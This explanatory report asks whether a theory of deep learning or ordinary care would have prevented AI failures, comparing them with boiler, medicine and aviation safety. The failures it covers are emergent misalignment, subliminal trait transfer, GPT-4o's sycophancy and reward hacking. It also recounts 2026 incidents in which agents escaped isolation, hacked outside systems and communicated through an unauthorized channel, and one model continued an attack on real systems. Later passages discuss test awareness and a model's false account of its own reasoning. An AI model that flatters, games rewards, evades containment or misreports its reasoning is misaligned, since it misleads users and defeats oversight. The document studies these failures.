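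This is evidence that a better theory could have predicted something, though less than the correlation suggests. Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the layer with the strongest correlation, so predictions for a single question would probably be weaker. Their measure also predicts which questions will draw bad answers once fine-tuning has caused misalignment, so Betley and colleagues couldn't have used it to predict that training on insecure code would cause misalignment.

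Li and colleagues also claim to have refuted the persona explanation. They reason that if fine-tuning gave a model an evil persona, a model only told to be evil should show the same pattern. On average it didn't (a correlation of −0.08, against −0.75 after fine-tuning). But that average covers four models whose correlations ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, and in one of them, OLMo 3.1, the instruction produced almost exactly the same correlation as fine-tuning. The two explanations may also be compatible, since questions that resemble the training data might be the most likely to bring out a persona.

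Ordinary testing could have caught the problem if it was broad enough. Testing only the model's coding would have shown it doing what its trainers wanted. But with a misalignment rate of 20%, testers who collected 14 answers to the unrelated questions would have had about a 96% chance of seeing at least one bad answer. Lower rates would take more answers to detect, and the rates are hard to measure. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports 27% to 35% after fine-tuning on medical, financial and sports data, but according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), any such figure depends on the judge, the threshold and the choice of questions. A low overall rate can also hide a large change in one kind of behavior. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that results can depend on superficial properties of the training data, such as the length of the responses.

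### Subliminal learning

Also in 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can acquire a trait from another model's output even when the output has no visible connection with the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeat the experiment with variations in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They instruct one model, the teacher, to love cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They filter out every reply that contains anything other than numbers and separators, then fine-tune a second copy of the model, the student, on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats. Afterwards the student is more likely to name the cat as its favorite animal. When they used wolves instead of cats, the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% in the best case under the model's default instructions.

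Developers often train one model on another's output, a practice called distillation. They can filter out visibly harmful text, but a filter can't remove a trait that no reader could find in the text. Cloud and colleagues found that misaligned behavior could also spread through such text.

They also proved a theorem about it. Suppose the teacher and the student start from the same weights, and training then changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ (a list with one number for each weight). The student now takes one step of gradient descent to make its outputs match the teacher's on some unrelated input. Let J be the table that records how much each output on that input changes when each weight rises slightly. For small changes, with squared error as the loss,

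teacher's outputs − student's outputs ≈ JΔ

student's step ≈ learning rate × JᵀJΔ

where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. To find out whether the student moves in the teacher's direction, multiply the two changes weight by weight and add up the products:

student's step · Δ ≈ learning rate × ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The right-hand side is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative. The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, whatever the input is about, unless the teacher's change doesn't affect those outputs.

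For example, say the teacher's two weights rose by 0.1 and 0.2. If the output on some unrelated input rises by 3 for each unit of the first weight and by 1 for each unit of the second, the teacher's output is now 0.5 higher than the student's. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step of training on the teacher's output raises the student's weights by 0.15 and 0.05, so both move in the same direction as the teacher's. If the teacher acquired its trait through one small gradient step, its weight change Δ points in the direction that lowers the loss on the trait. To a first approximation, the student's loss on the trait therefore also falls or, at worst, stays the same.

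The effect depends on the shared starting point. If the student starts from other weights, its outputs differ from the teacher's for many reasons unrelated to Δ, and the sum can be negative. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) describes this as a need for shared internal structure, since the student can trace a pattern of numbers back to its trait only if it connects the two in the same way as the teacher. This would also explain why shuffling the numbers within the replies destroys the effect.

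*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes a clean demonstration in small classifiers. The teacher learns to recognize handwritten digits but also has extra outputs that play no part in its training. The student learns to copy only those extra outputs, on images of random noise. Its training includes no digits or labels, yet it acquires some of the teacher's ability to classify digits.

The theorem explains much less about language models. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that it covers only the first training step and doesn't guarantee that later steps keep moving the student toward the teacher. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) presents evidence that they do, but only for digit classifiers. The theorem also doesn't predict the size of the effect, so it can't explain why Nief and colleagues transmitted a liking for wolves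 but not for dolphins. In their animal experiments, the teacher got its trait from an instruction rather than a change to its weights, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

The effect depends on the training method in ways the theorem doesn't predict. Nief and colleagues found it only with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and learns a small adjustment to them. The effect was weak or absent when the adjustment had too few or too many parameters, and it disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also usually faded when they changed the instructions that the student had seen during training. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise reports no effect from full fine-tuning in three language models. The effect also didn't appear with plain stochastic gradient descent, even when the training loss was about as low as with Adam,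 an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight.

The theorem describes plain gradient descent, while the effect in these language models appeared with a different optimizer. These are consistent, because the theorem allows an effect too small to notice. Under a rival account, the student learns a fixed shift in its internal activity that imitates the teacher's instruction. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) gives this account partial support. Across 30 students, the shift resembled the one the instruction produces (a cosine similarity of 0.63, where 1 means the same direction), but the students moved only 26% of the way.

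No theory seems to have predicted subliminal learning, although one could have. The proof needs only calculus and linear algebra that theorists had long known, but they had not asked the question. Ordinary testing would catch the effect only if testers asked the student about the right trait. The theorem does suggest the simple precaution of choosing a teacher and a student that started from different weights. Among these cases, this is probably the clearest example of a theoretical result leading directly to safety advice.

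### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. The company reported in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of the causes. The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to reinforcement learning, in which a model writes responses and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the influence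 of its main score, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

The update generally did well in offline evaluations, including those of behavior, and users seemed to like it in a trial with a small share of them. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI decided to trust the evaluation and trial results. Its launch checks included no test for sycophancy, even though its staff had discussed the risk for some time. The user trial was a weak check for sycophancy because people who enjoy flattery will rate it highly in a trial, just as they do in the feedback used for training.

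Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, later worked out when training on human preferences makes a model more sycophantic. They study an idealized form of training that maximizes the score while keeping the model close to its earlier behavior. The best solution has a simple form:

new probability of a response ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

where β measures how hard training pushes toward high scores. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model agrees 20% of the time. If agreement scores 1, correction scores 0 and β is 1, the chance of agreement rises to about 40%. At β = 2 it rises to about 65%. A model that agreed only 1% of the time would rise to just 2.7% at β = 1, so a model that is confident of the facts has some protection.

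When β is small, the direction of the change in behavior depends on whether agreeing responses score higher on average than correcting ones. Developers can measure this before training by sampling responses from the existing model and scoring them. In their experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that differences in average score were common and predicted the direction of the change.

Their theory came too late for the GPT-4o update, but the danger was already known. They cite evidence of sycophancy in language models from 2022 onward, along with earlier suggestions that human feedback strengthens it. Their theory also describes optimizing a score rather than deep learning, since it treats the probabilities of responses as quantities that training can set freely and includes no neural network. With it, OpenAI could have known to compare the scores of responses that agree with users and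 responses that correct them. But testing the finished model for sycophancy would have been at least as useful, and OpenAI could have done that without any theory.

### Reward hacking, a failure that people foresaw

Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task the score was supposed to measure. Researchers described it long before it became common in language models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) cites an example from a decade earlier, in which a program playing a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race.

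People could foresee this without knowing how networks learn. If a system can score high without doing the task, then training that favors high scores will favor that behavior whenever the system happens to try it. Shapira and colleagues' formula expresses the same idea if sycophancy is replaced with any unwanted behavior. People can't tell from this argument which loophole a system will find, and the problem still spread.

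The side effects of reward hacking are harder to foresee. Wang and colleagues found that a model which had learned to cheat on real coding tasks was more inclined to deceive and to sabotage oversight, though it was not broadly misaligned. Li and colleagues cite a later study, by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which reward hacking did lead to emergent misalignment. We can't predict from a general argument about scores when cheating on one task will spread to other behavior.

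### The 2026 agent incidents

In July 2026, agents (programs in which a model takes actions on a computer) built on OpenAI's models got around their isolation during internal cybersecurity tests. They broke into some of OpenAI's research systems and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts machine learning models and data. OpenAI calls reward hacking a primary cause. The agents were looking online for answers to their test tasks. Similar probing had become more frequent in an earlier training run, and training had reinforced it.

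Badly chosen tasks made this worse. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another through an unauthorized channel. Agents rarely gave up on a task that seemed impossible. OpenAI also hadn't applied safeguards that it uses in its products. In later tests, the production version of its software and instructions reduced the models' tendency to break into infrastructure by more than a factor of 100. The company estimates that if its existing monitoring system had been running, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

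A team at OpenAI observed unauthorized communication and internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't appreciate the significance of what that team had seen. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI nonetheless concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

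After the OpenAI disclosure, Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents, involving six runs. In each, its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traces them to a misunderstanding with a testing partner. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online. Checking the connections beforehand and monitoring the tests live could have exposed the mistake. Anthropic judges the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a model and connects it to tools).

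That judgment applies better to the causes of the access than to the models' behavior afterward. One model recognized that it had reached real systems and continued the attack. Another correctly considered that it might be on the real internet, but then reasoned itself back into believing it was in a simulation. The newest model stopped when it found evidence that its target was real. Anthropic cautions that these weren't controlled comparisons.

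AI agents can exceed their instructions even when nobody has misconfigured their internet access. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, agents took unauthorized actions in the real world in 10 of 122 runs, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off some safeguards. Investigators found no resulting harm, and the rate doesn't apply to ordinary products.

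### Would theory or ordinary care have prevented more harm?

The evidence for emergent misalignment and subliminal learning comes mainly from experiments. The GPT-4o update and the agent incidents affected people and organizations outside the laboratory, but ordinary care would have prevented most of the known harm. Testing for sycophancy, configuring machines correctly and monitoring the agents during tests would have required no new science, and even a complete theory of deep learning wouldn't have revealed to Anthropic that its partner's machines were online.

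This comparison may be biased, because most of the evidence comes from companies investigating themselves, and a company may find it easier to admit to a missing check than to say that it doesn't understand its product. OpenAI commissioned an outside analysis from two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, but asked them to cover only July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's account of how the behavior arose in training during May and June therefore rests largely on its own investigation.

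Hindsight also makes the missing checks look more obvious than they were. OpenAI tested the GPT-4o update extensively, but not for the problem it turned out to have. It had also tested its agents' isolation, in which the agents then found previously unknown flaws. Containment will probably get harder as models become more capable, so ordinary care may prevent a smaller share of failures.

Theory could have helped most with the unauthorized communication among OpenAI's agents. The company had trained its models to work together on some tasks, and it believes this behavior generalized to tasks they were supposed to do alone. Emergent misalignment raises the same question of how training on one task changes behavior on others. Li and colleagues' measure of distance is an early attempt to answer that question, but they have tested the measure only on fine-tuning from written examples, not on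 the reinforcement learning that shaped OpenAI's agents.

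## How have other technologies been made safe without a full theory?

Writers who want a theory of deep learning often compare today's AI with the steam engine of the early 1800s. Hoogland gives one of the more detailed versions. People improved engines by tinkering until the engines ran at pressures they didn't understand. After a fatal explosion at Norwich in 1817, a parliamentary committee recommended better materials, safety valves and pressure tests. Thermodynamics followed decades later, and Hoogland argues that engineers eventually needed this kind of theory to design safe systems. Historians and economists have counted boiler explosions in some detail, so we can check whether theory reduced them.

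### A century of boiler explosions

James Watt's engines used steam at only 5 to 15 pounds per square inch (psi), and he opposed higher pressures as too dangerous. Soon after his patent expired in 1800, Richard Trevithick in England and Oliver Evans in the United States built high-pressure engines, which were more powerful and burned less fuel for the same work. Nancy Leveson, a specialist in the safety of software and other complex systems, tells this history in a 1994 essay reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021). She writes that engineers quickly learned how steam acts in a cylinder but knew little about corrosion or why boilers burst.

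A river steamer's boiler blew up at Norwich just after the boat had set off. Hansard, the record of British parliamentary debates, puts the deaths at eleven, while Hoogland puts them at ten. The member who proposed a bill in response blamed bad construction and a man who had insisted on loading the safety valve, which stopped it from releasing steam. His bill would have required an engineer to certify that every passenger steamboat had a wrought-iron boiler and proper valves, but it did not pass. According to Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, the committee's proposal for inspections also came to nothing, because the state had no engineers to carry them out.

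The United States paid for research on boiler explosions before it regulated boilers. In 1830 an explosion on the steamboat *Helen McGregor* near Memphis killed about 60 people, and the Treasury then funded experiments at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia, which included blowing up boilers in a quarry. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, report that the Institute's team disproved the popular belief that water in an overheated boiler splits into hydrogen and oxygen, which explode. The team also showed that a boiler can burst without a sudden rise in pressure.

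Congress passed its first steamboat safety law in 1838. Local federal judges appointed inspectors to examine boilers twice a year, but the inspectors had no criteria to apply, and their income came from a $5 fee that the owner paid for each visit. The much stricter Act of 1852 required inspectors to test each boiler once a year by filling it with water and raising the pressure to one and a half times its working level. The law also limited working pressure to 110 psi, required a locked safety valve that the crew couldn't tamper with, and had inspectors license engineers.

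Langlois and colleagues estimated how far people traveled on the western rivers each year, so we can compare rates instead of totals. The table averages their annual figures over several periods.

| Period | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 44 | 238 |
| 1833–37 (before the first Act) | 23 | 221 |
| 1839–43 (after the first Act) | 10 | 83 |
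| 1848–52 (before the second Act) | 8 | 105 |
| 1853–60 (after the second Act) | 2.3 | 28 |

Travel was becoming safer long before Congress passed an effective law. The explosion rate more than halved around the time of the first Act, but Langlois and colleagues found no effect of that law after allowing for the existing trend. They did find an effect of the second Act. Their model implies that if the earlier pattern had continued, there would have been about 6.4 explosions per billion person-miles in 1853–60, nearly three times the actual rate. They caution that other changes could have contributed, and their paper is a first draft based on 36 years of data.

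Much of the earlier improvement came from small changes by people who had no good theory of explosions. Most boiler explosions happened at or near a dock. The pumps that supplied water to the boilers ran off the main drive shaft, so the water level fell whenever a boat stopped with its fires burning. Crews knew that low water levels were associated with explosions, but they couldn't explain why. Shortly before 1852, many boats got a separate pump that kept working at the dock.

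Langlois and colleagues suggest that government research may have done more for safety than regulation did. Their statistics don't test this, and the Franklin Institute's findings spread slowly. Only 500 copies of its report were printed, though it also appeared in the Institute's journal. A government report with long extracts from it reached 10,000 copies in 1849, but that was so close to the second Act that annual figures can hardly separate the effects of the two.

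### Inspectors, insurers and the boiler code

Factory boilers were a growing problem in Britain around 1850, just as physicists were working out the laws of thermodynamics. Bartrip gives 104 recorded explosions in the 1840s, 248 in the 1850s and 483 in the 1860s. Better records and wider use explain part of the rise, but deaths also grew faster than the horsepower of stationary engines from about 1840 to 1869.

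Manufacturers in Manchester founded an association in 1855 to inspect one another's boilers, partly to keep the government out. Insurance companies soon overtook it. Fressoz reports in *The Political Economy of Safety Standards* that one insurer charged 17 shillings a year to inspect a boiler and only 3 to insure it, so it was mainly selling prevention. In the 1860s, about 2 in 10,000 inspected boilers exploded each year, compared with about 6 in 10,000 for Britain as a whole. Inspection may not explain the whole difference, because careful owners may have been more likely to buy insurance. But the national rate also fell from the 1870s, as inspection spread to about half of all boilers.

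France had chosen technical standards instead. A formula of 1828 set the minimum thickness of a boiler's wall:

thickness = 0.018 × diameter × (pressure − 1) + 3

France required a boiler one meter across working at 5 atmospheres to have a wall about 10 millimeters thick. French state engineers inspected boilers once a year and looked only at the outside, while British insurers came about five times a year and also looked inside. The two countries had similar explosion rates in the 1860s. France dropped the thickness rule in 1865 and moved toward the British system.

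Fressoz also compares four countries in 1882–92, when engineers in all of them could read the same physics:

| Country | Explosions per 10,000 boilers | Deaths per 10,000 boilers |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| France | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| United Kingdom | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| United States | 20 | 29 |

In 1905, boiler explosions killed 14 people in Britain and 383 in the United States, according to Leveson's essay. The United States had no safety standards for boilers except on steamboats. The lack of rules may not be the only reason for the difference, because many American boilers were also in remote sawmills with poor machinery.

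Inspection also had limits. In March 1905 a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people, although an inspector had examined the boiler the previous December. *Learning from Ignorance* (Thomson, 2013) traces the American boiler code to this accident and another one nearby. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) issued the code in 1914, with rules on details such as rivet spacing and relief valve capacity, and most states later wrote it into law. American boiler explosions had almost disappeared by about 1970. Thomson credits better steel, welding and operation, along with new ways of finding hidden cracks and an understanding of how metal fractures. Power stations now use steam at about 160 atmospheres, while nineteenth-century boilers rarely went above 10.

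### Did accidents fall because science caught up?

In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Leveson writes that inventions often get ahead of the science behind them, and that the result has always been "increased risk and accidents until science and engineering caught up". For example, she argues that boiler safety devices failed because engineers didn't understand what went on inside a boiler, and that effective measures had to wait for that understanding, which came well after the middle of the nineteenth century.

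Accidents did increase on the western rivers, from 4 explosions in 1825 to 16 in 1852, but travel grew about fortyfold, so the rate per mile fell to a tenth of its earlier level. The science also doesn't seem to have been enough to make boilers safe, because American factory boilers kept exploding for decades after it was available. Leveson herself credits the 1852 Act with reducing steamboat accidents, and enforced standards with the later fall in Britain. Her claim is easier to defend if "engineering" includes inspection and standards, but then it no longer supports the view that safety has to wait for a theory.

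Her argument about safety devices is better supported. French engineers, for example, put a second valve under lock to stop workers from interfering with it. Critics in the industrial town of Mulhouse pointed out that nobody could then check whether the valve had stuck.

Of the possible causes, inspection and standards have the best support in the figures, and knowledge of materials probably explains much of the improvement in the twentieth century. Thermodynamics has the weakest case. It explains how much work an engine can get from heat, whereas a boiler bursts when its wall is too weak for the pressure inside. For a cylinder with a thin wall,

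stress in the wall = pressure × diameter / (2 × thickness)

A typical western steamboat boiler was 42 inches across and made of quarter-inch wrought iron. At a steam pressure of 110 psi, the stress in the iron was about 9,200 psi. Sound wrought iron breaks at roughly 50,000 psi, so it could bear about five times that stress, although rivet holes, corrosion and bad metal reduced this margin.

The formula also shows why the water test was so useful. Stress rises in proportion to pressure, so a boiler that holds at 165 psi will very probably hold at 110 psi or any other lower pressure, at least until it wears or corrodes. Boilers became much safer without a full theory of steam, but the inspectors had a simple and correct theory of the part that broke.

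Nobody has found a comparable relation for neural networks. Testers can make inputs harder, but they have no single scale on which passing a hard test guarantees success on all the easier ones. D'Amour and colleagues found that a network's score on one stress test may be a poor predictor of its score on another. AI developers can adopt institutions such as independent inspection and insurers with money at stake, but they don't yet have an equivalent of the test that made boiler inspections informative.

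### Medicines that worked before anyone knew how

Medicine better supports the view that AI can do without a theory. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but the pharmacologist John Vane didn't show until 1971 that it blocks the production of prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and inflammation. Surgeons have used general anesthesia since the 1840s. Researchers have found many of the molecules that anesthetics act on, but they still don't agree on how the drugs cause unconsciousness.

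Neither treatment was safe at first. In January 1848, a 15-year-old English girl named Hannah Greener died under chloroform while having a toenail removed. A century later, Henry Beecher and Donald Todd reviewed almost 600,000 operations at ten American hospitals and estimated that anesthesia had contributed to one death for every 1,560 patients. Modern estimates for rich countries are often closer to one in 100,000, although studies define such deaths differently. Since Beecher and Todd's review, anesthetists have gained better drugs, better training, and instruments that track a patient's oxygen and breathing throughout an operation.

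As with boilers, it is hard to tell how much each change contributed. In a trial published in 1993, researchers randomly assigned 20,802 patients to surgery with or without a pulse oximeter, a clip that measures oxygen in the blood. Staff using the device noticed far more cases of low oxygen, but the researchers did not find fewer serious complications.

Monitoring can be slow to find a rare harm, as it was with aspirin. Parents had given the drug to feverish children for decades before studies in the early 1980s linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal disease of the brain and liver. The studies compared children who developed the syndrome with children who had similar infections but did not develop it. Vane's explanation of how aspirin works, published about ten years earlier, had not revealed this risk. Cases fell sharply after health authorities advised parents against giving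 children aspirin.

Doctors could learn from experience in this way for several reasons. An aspirin tablet contains the same compound as it did in 1899, so evidence about it accumulates. Most harm from a drug falls on one patient at a time, and a doctor who sees it can stop the treatment. Researchers can count deaths and assign patients to treatments at random. A drug also can't change how it acts in response to being tested.

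AI systems meet these conditions to very different degrees. A network that screens eye photographs for disease meets most of them if its weights are frozen and specialists check a sample of its results. Hospitals could test it much as they test a drug, as long as they repeat the tests when their cameras or patient population change.

Chatbots meet fewer of the conditions that have made other technologies safe without a full theory. Developers replace them often, and even fine-tuning on a narrow task can change their behavior broadly, so evidence about one version may not apply to the next. Every copy of a model also has the same defects. Companies do run trials on users, but OpenAI's trial of its GPT-4o update didn't reveal the model's sycophancy. The comparison is weaker still for agents that act on computers. Their actions can be hard to reverse, and one of Anthropic's models reasoned during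 a test about whether its surroundings were real.

### Evidence before the first flight

Aviation regulators address the risk of fatal defects before accidents reveal them. Under European and American guidance for large passenger aircraft, a catastrophic failure condition, meaning one that would prevent safe flight and landing, should have an average probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. No single failure may cause such a condition.

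The number comes from a rough calculation. Historically, there was about one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of these resulted from faults in the aircraft's systems. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potential catastrophic failure conditions and divided the risk equally among them:

10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹

No manufacturer could demonstrate by flying that a failure happens at most once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, it would need 3 billion hours without such a failure, or 1,000 aircraft in the air nonstop for about 340 years. Engineers instead combine the known failure rates of parts. If two independent parts each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in any given hour is one in 10 billion.

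That multiplication is valid only if the parts fail independently, but a design mistake affects every copy of a part. In her essay, Leveson criticizes aircraft makers for overlooking this in software. They had separate teams write versions of the same program and used the majority answer, but experiments cast doubt on the assumption that the versions would fail independently. Redundancy can also add faults. In her 2004 paper, she reports that all the software problems during flight tests of one NASA experimental aircraft came from the system that managed the redundancy.

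Copies of a neural network would probably make poor backups for the same reason. D'Amour and colleagues tested 50 copies of a network on pixelated images. Most of the loss in accuracy was common to all 50, so a majority vote would have recovered little of it.

Aviation authorities therefore don't ask for a measured failure rate for conventional software. Under the main standard, DO-178C, developers write down what the software must do, trace each requirement to the code that carries it out, and test the code more thoroughly when an error would have worse consequences. This shows that the developers worked carefully, but it doesn't prove that errors occur less than once in a billion hours. Even this evidence depends on people being able to read the code and say what each part is for, which nobody can do with the weights of a neural network.

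The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been looking for a substitute since about 2020, when it and the Swiss company Daedalean published a report on design assurance for neural networks. Their main example was a network that uses a camera to guide a landing. They proposed extending the usual development process with steps for managing the data, training the network and checking what it has learned. They published a second report in 2021.

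EASA then issued a concept paper in 2021 on systems that assist people and another in 2024 on systems that also work in a team with them. Under these papers, applicants should define the conditions in which the network will operate, such as weather, lighting and runway types, and show that the data represent those conditions. They should also test the network's stability under small changes in its input and monitor it in use. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI based on this work and opened them to public comment.

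Theory falls short where the concept papers ask for quantified guarantees of generalization. Such a guarantee would have roughly this form, where ε and δ are small numbers:

with probability at least 1 − δ, error in use ≤ measured error + ε

Bounds on a network's error rate that are calculated from its size and the amount of training data are usually vacuous for large networks. Applicants can get a useful bound from a separate test set without any theory of deep learning, but it holds only for inputs drawn independently from the same conditions as the test images. Images from a landing camera don't meet that requirement. At 30 images a second, the camera produces 108,000 an hour, so a network that misreads one image in 100,000 makes about one mistake an hour. If the mistakes were independent, the system could ignore most of them by comparing successive images, but fog or an unusual runway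 marking can make the network misread many images in a row.

Proving a small average error would not be enough either, because the network could still fail completely in one rare combination of conditions. To rule that out, applicants would need to know which differences between runways affect the network's performance. They can collect more data on the combinations they think of, but they have no theory for identifying the rest.

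Designers can reduce what they need to prove by giving the network a less critical job. A pilot or a conventional system can check the network's output, and a monitor can switch the network off outside its approved conditions. Leveson's essay describes a similar choice in nuclear power. Ontario Hydro's first computerized shutdown system had about 6,000 lines of deliberately simple code, which engineers could verify in detail. The system planned for Britain's Sizewell B reactor had 100,000 lines and was beyond the verification methods of the time.

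This approach works for a landing camera because its designers can define a correct output and rely on the pilot when the network's output is uncertain. A general-purpose language model has no comparable list of operating conditions, and for many requests its developers can't specify a correct answer in advance. They would have trouble with the first step of EASA's process, well before they had to provide a generalization bound.

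## What limits of models has interpretability exposed?

Nobody can read a trained network's weights the way engineers read flight software, so interpretability researchers have to work out after training what the network computes. They have found networks that got the right answer from the wrong evidence, and language models whose explanations of their own reasoning were false. Ordinary tests missed some of these problems, but a tester who knew what to try could have found others without looking inside the network.

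### Heat maps and the horse classifier

A heat map shows which parts of an input most influenced a network's output. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, made theirs with a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts from the score for one answer, such as "horse", and passes that score backward through the layers. In the simplest version, each unit divides its share among the units that feed into it, in proportion to how much each contributed. At the end every pixel has a relevance R, and the relevances add up to the score:

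R₁ + R₂ + … + R_d = score

Suppose a score of 10 comes from two units that contributed 8 and 2. If the first unit got three quarters of its input from the lower left corner of the picture and the rest from the horse, it passes 6 to the corner and 2 to the horse. If the second unit responded only to the horse, the totals are 6 for the corner and 4 for the horse.

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two image classifiers, a deep network and an older Fisher vector model, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. Both did very well on the test images. For horse pictures, the deep network's heat maps highlighted the horse and its rider, while the older model's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source. When the researchers cut out the tag, the older model became much less confident in the label "horse". When they pasted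 the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the model's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading his questioners' faces (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024).

This study's most famous finding is about the Fisher vector classifier, which was not a deep network, but the deep network also used a shortcut. It needed square pictures, so the software padded their borders. On airplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network learned to treat it as a sign of an airplane. The researchers missed this when they looked through the heat maps by hand, and found it only after a program had grouped similar maps.

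Test accuracy could not have revealed either shortcut, because the test photographs came from the same collection and had the same tags and borders. Cropping pictures or changing their padding would have exposed both, but nobody had a reason to try. In another of the study's examples, people could have seen the problem just by watching a network play a pinball video game. It played better than humans but never used the flippers, instead nudging the table so that the ball kept passing over a scoring switch.

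### Reading and changing internal activity

A heat map shows where the evidence was, but not what the network made of it. (Researchers also dispute how faithful heat maps are.) A probe looks for a particular piece of information inside the network. Researchers record the activity of one layer on many inputs, label each input, and train a simple classifier to predict the labels from the activity:

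probability of the label = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activity values, w and b are numbers that the probe learns, and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025), one language model marked the passages in which a second model hinted that it was being tested. Researchers then trained a probe to detect the same distinction in the second model's activity. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) notes that probing has an advantage over asking the model, because a question about testing can itself reveal the test.

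A probe may find information that the network never uses. To check whether it matters, researchers intervene, which means that they change the activity and see whether the output changes as they predicted. One common intervention is steering:

new activity = h + αv

The direction v is often the average activity on one kind of input minus the average on another, such as test scenarios and real ones. A positive α strengthens whatever the direction represents, and a negative α weakens it. Researchers can also remove the direction entirely, which they call ablation. If h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), ablation leaves (0, 4). Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes steering as often brittle and unreliable, so a failed intervention isn't strong evidence that the information was irrelevant.

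Probes also require researchers to decide in advance what to look for. They can't just read off what each unit does, because most units respond to many unrelated things, probably because networks represent more concepts than they have units. A sparse autoencoder deals with this by rewriting the activity as a sum of learned directions:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each direction d is a feature, and each f is the strength of that feature. Training rewards the autoencoder for reproducing h while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero. Researchers then read the texts where a feature is strongest and give it a label, such as "Texas". The labels are human interpretations, and critics doubt that the features are always the units a network uses.

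Attribution graphs connect features into a sequence of steps. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by Anthropic, where they work. They trained a network similar to a sparse autoencoder, with 30 million features, to approximate part of the model's computation. For a single prompt, they calculated how strongly each active feature affected later features and the answer, then removed the weak links. Because the approximation is imperfect, the graph is a hypothesis about the model, which they tested by intervening in the original model.

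For example, the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorized that answer, and testing its answers alone would not show whether it had. The graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which made "Austin" more likely, alongside a direct link from Dallas to Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

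The findings below from Claude 3.5 Haiku are all successes that Lindsey and colleagues chose to present. The researchers say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### A false account of its own arithmetic

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers that 36 + 59 is 95. Its graph has two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer, using features for numbers near 36 and near 60 to activate a feature for sums near 92. The other works out the last digit, using a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 and favors answers ending in 5. The rough estimate is good enough because 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

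When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got the answer, it said that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. That is the method taught in school, but the graph showed no sign of it. They explain that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. It picked up the explanation from texts in which people describe how they add.

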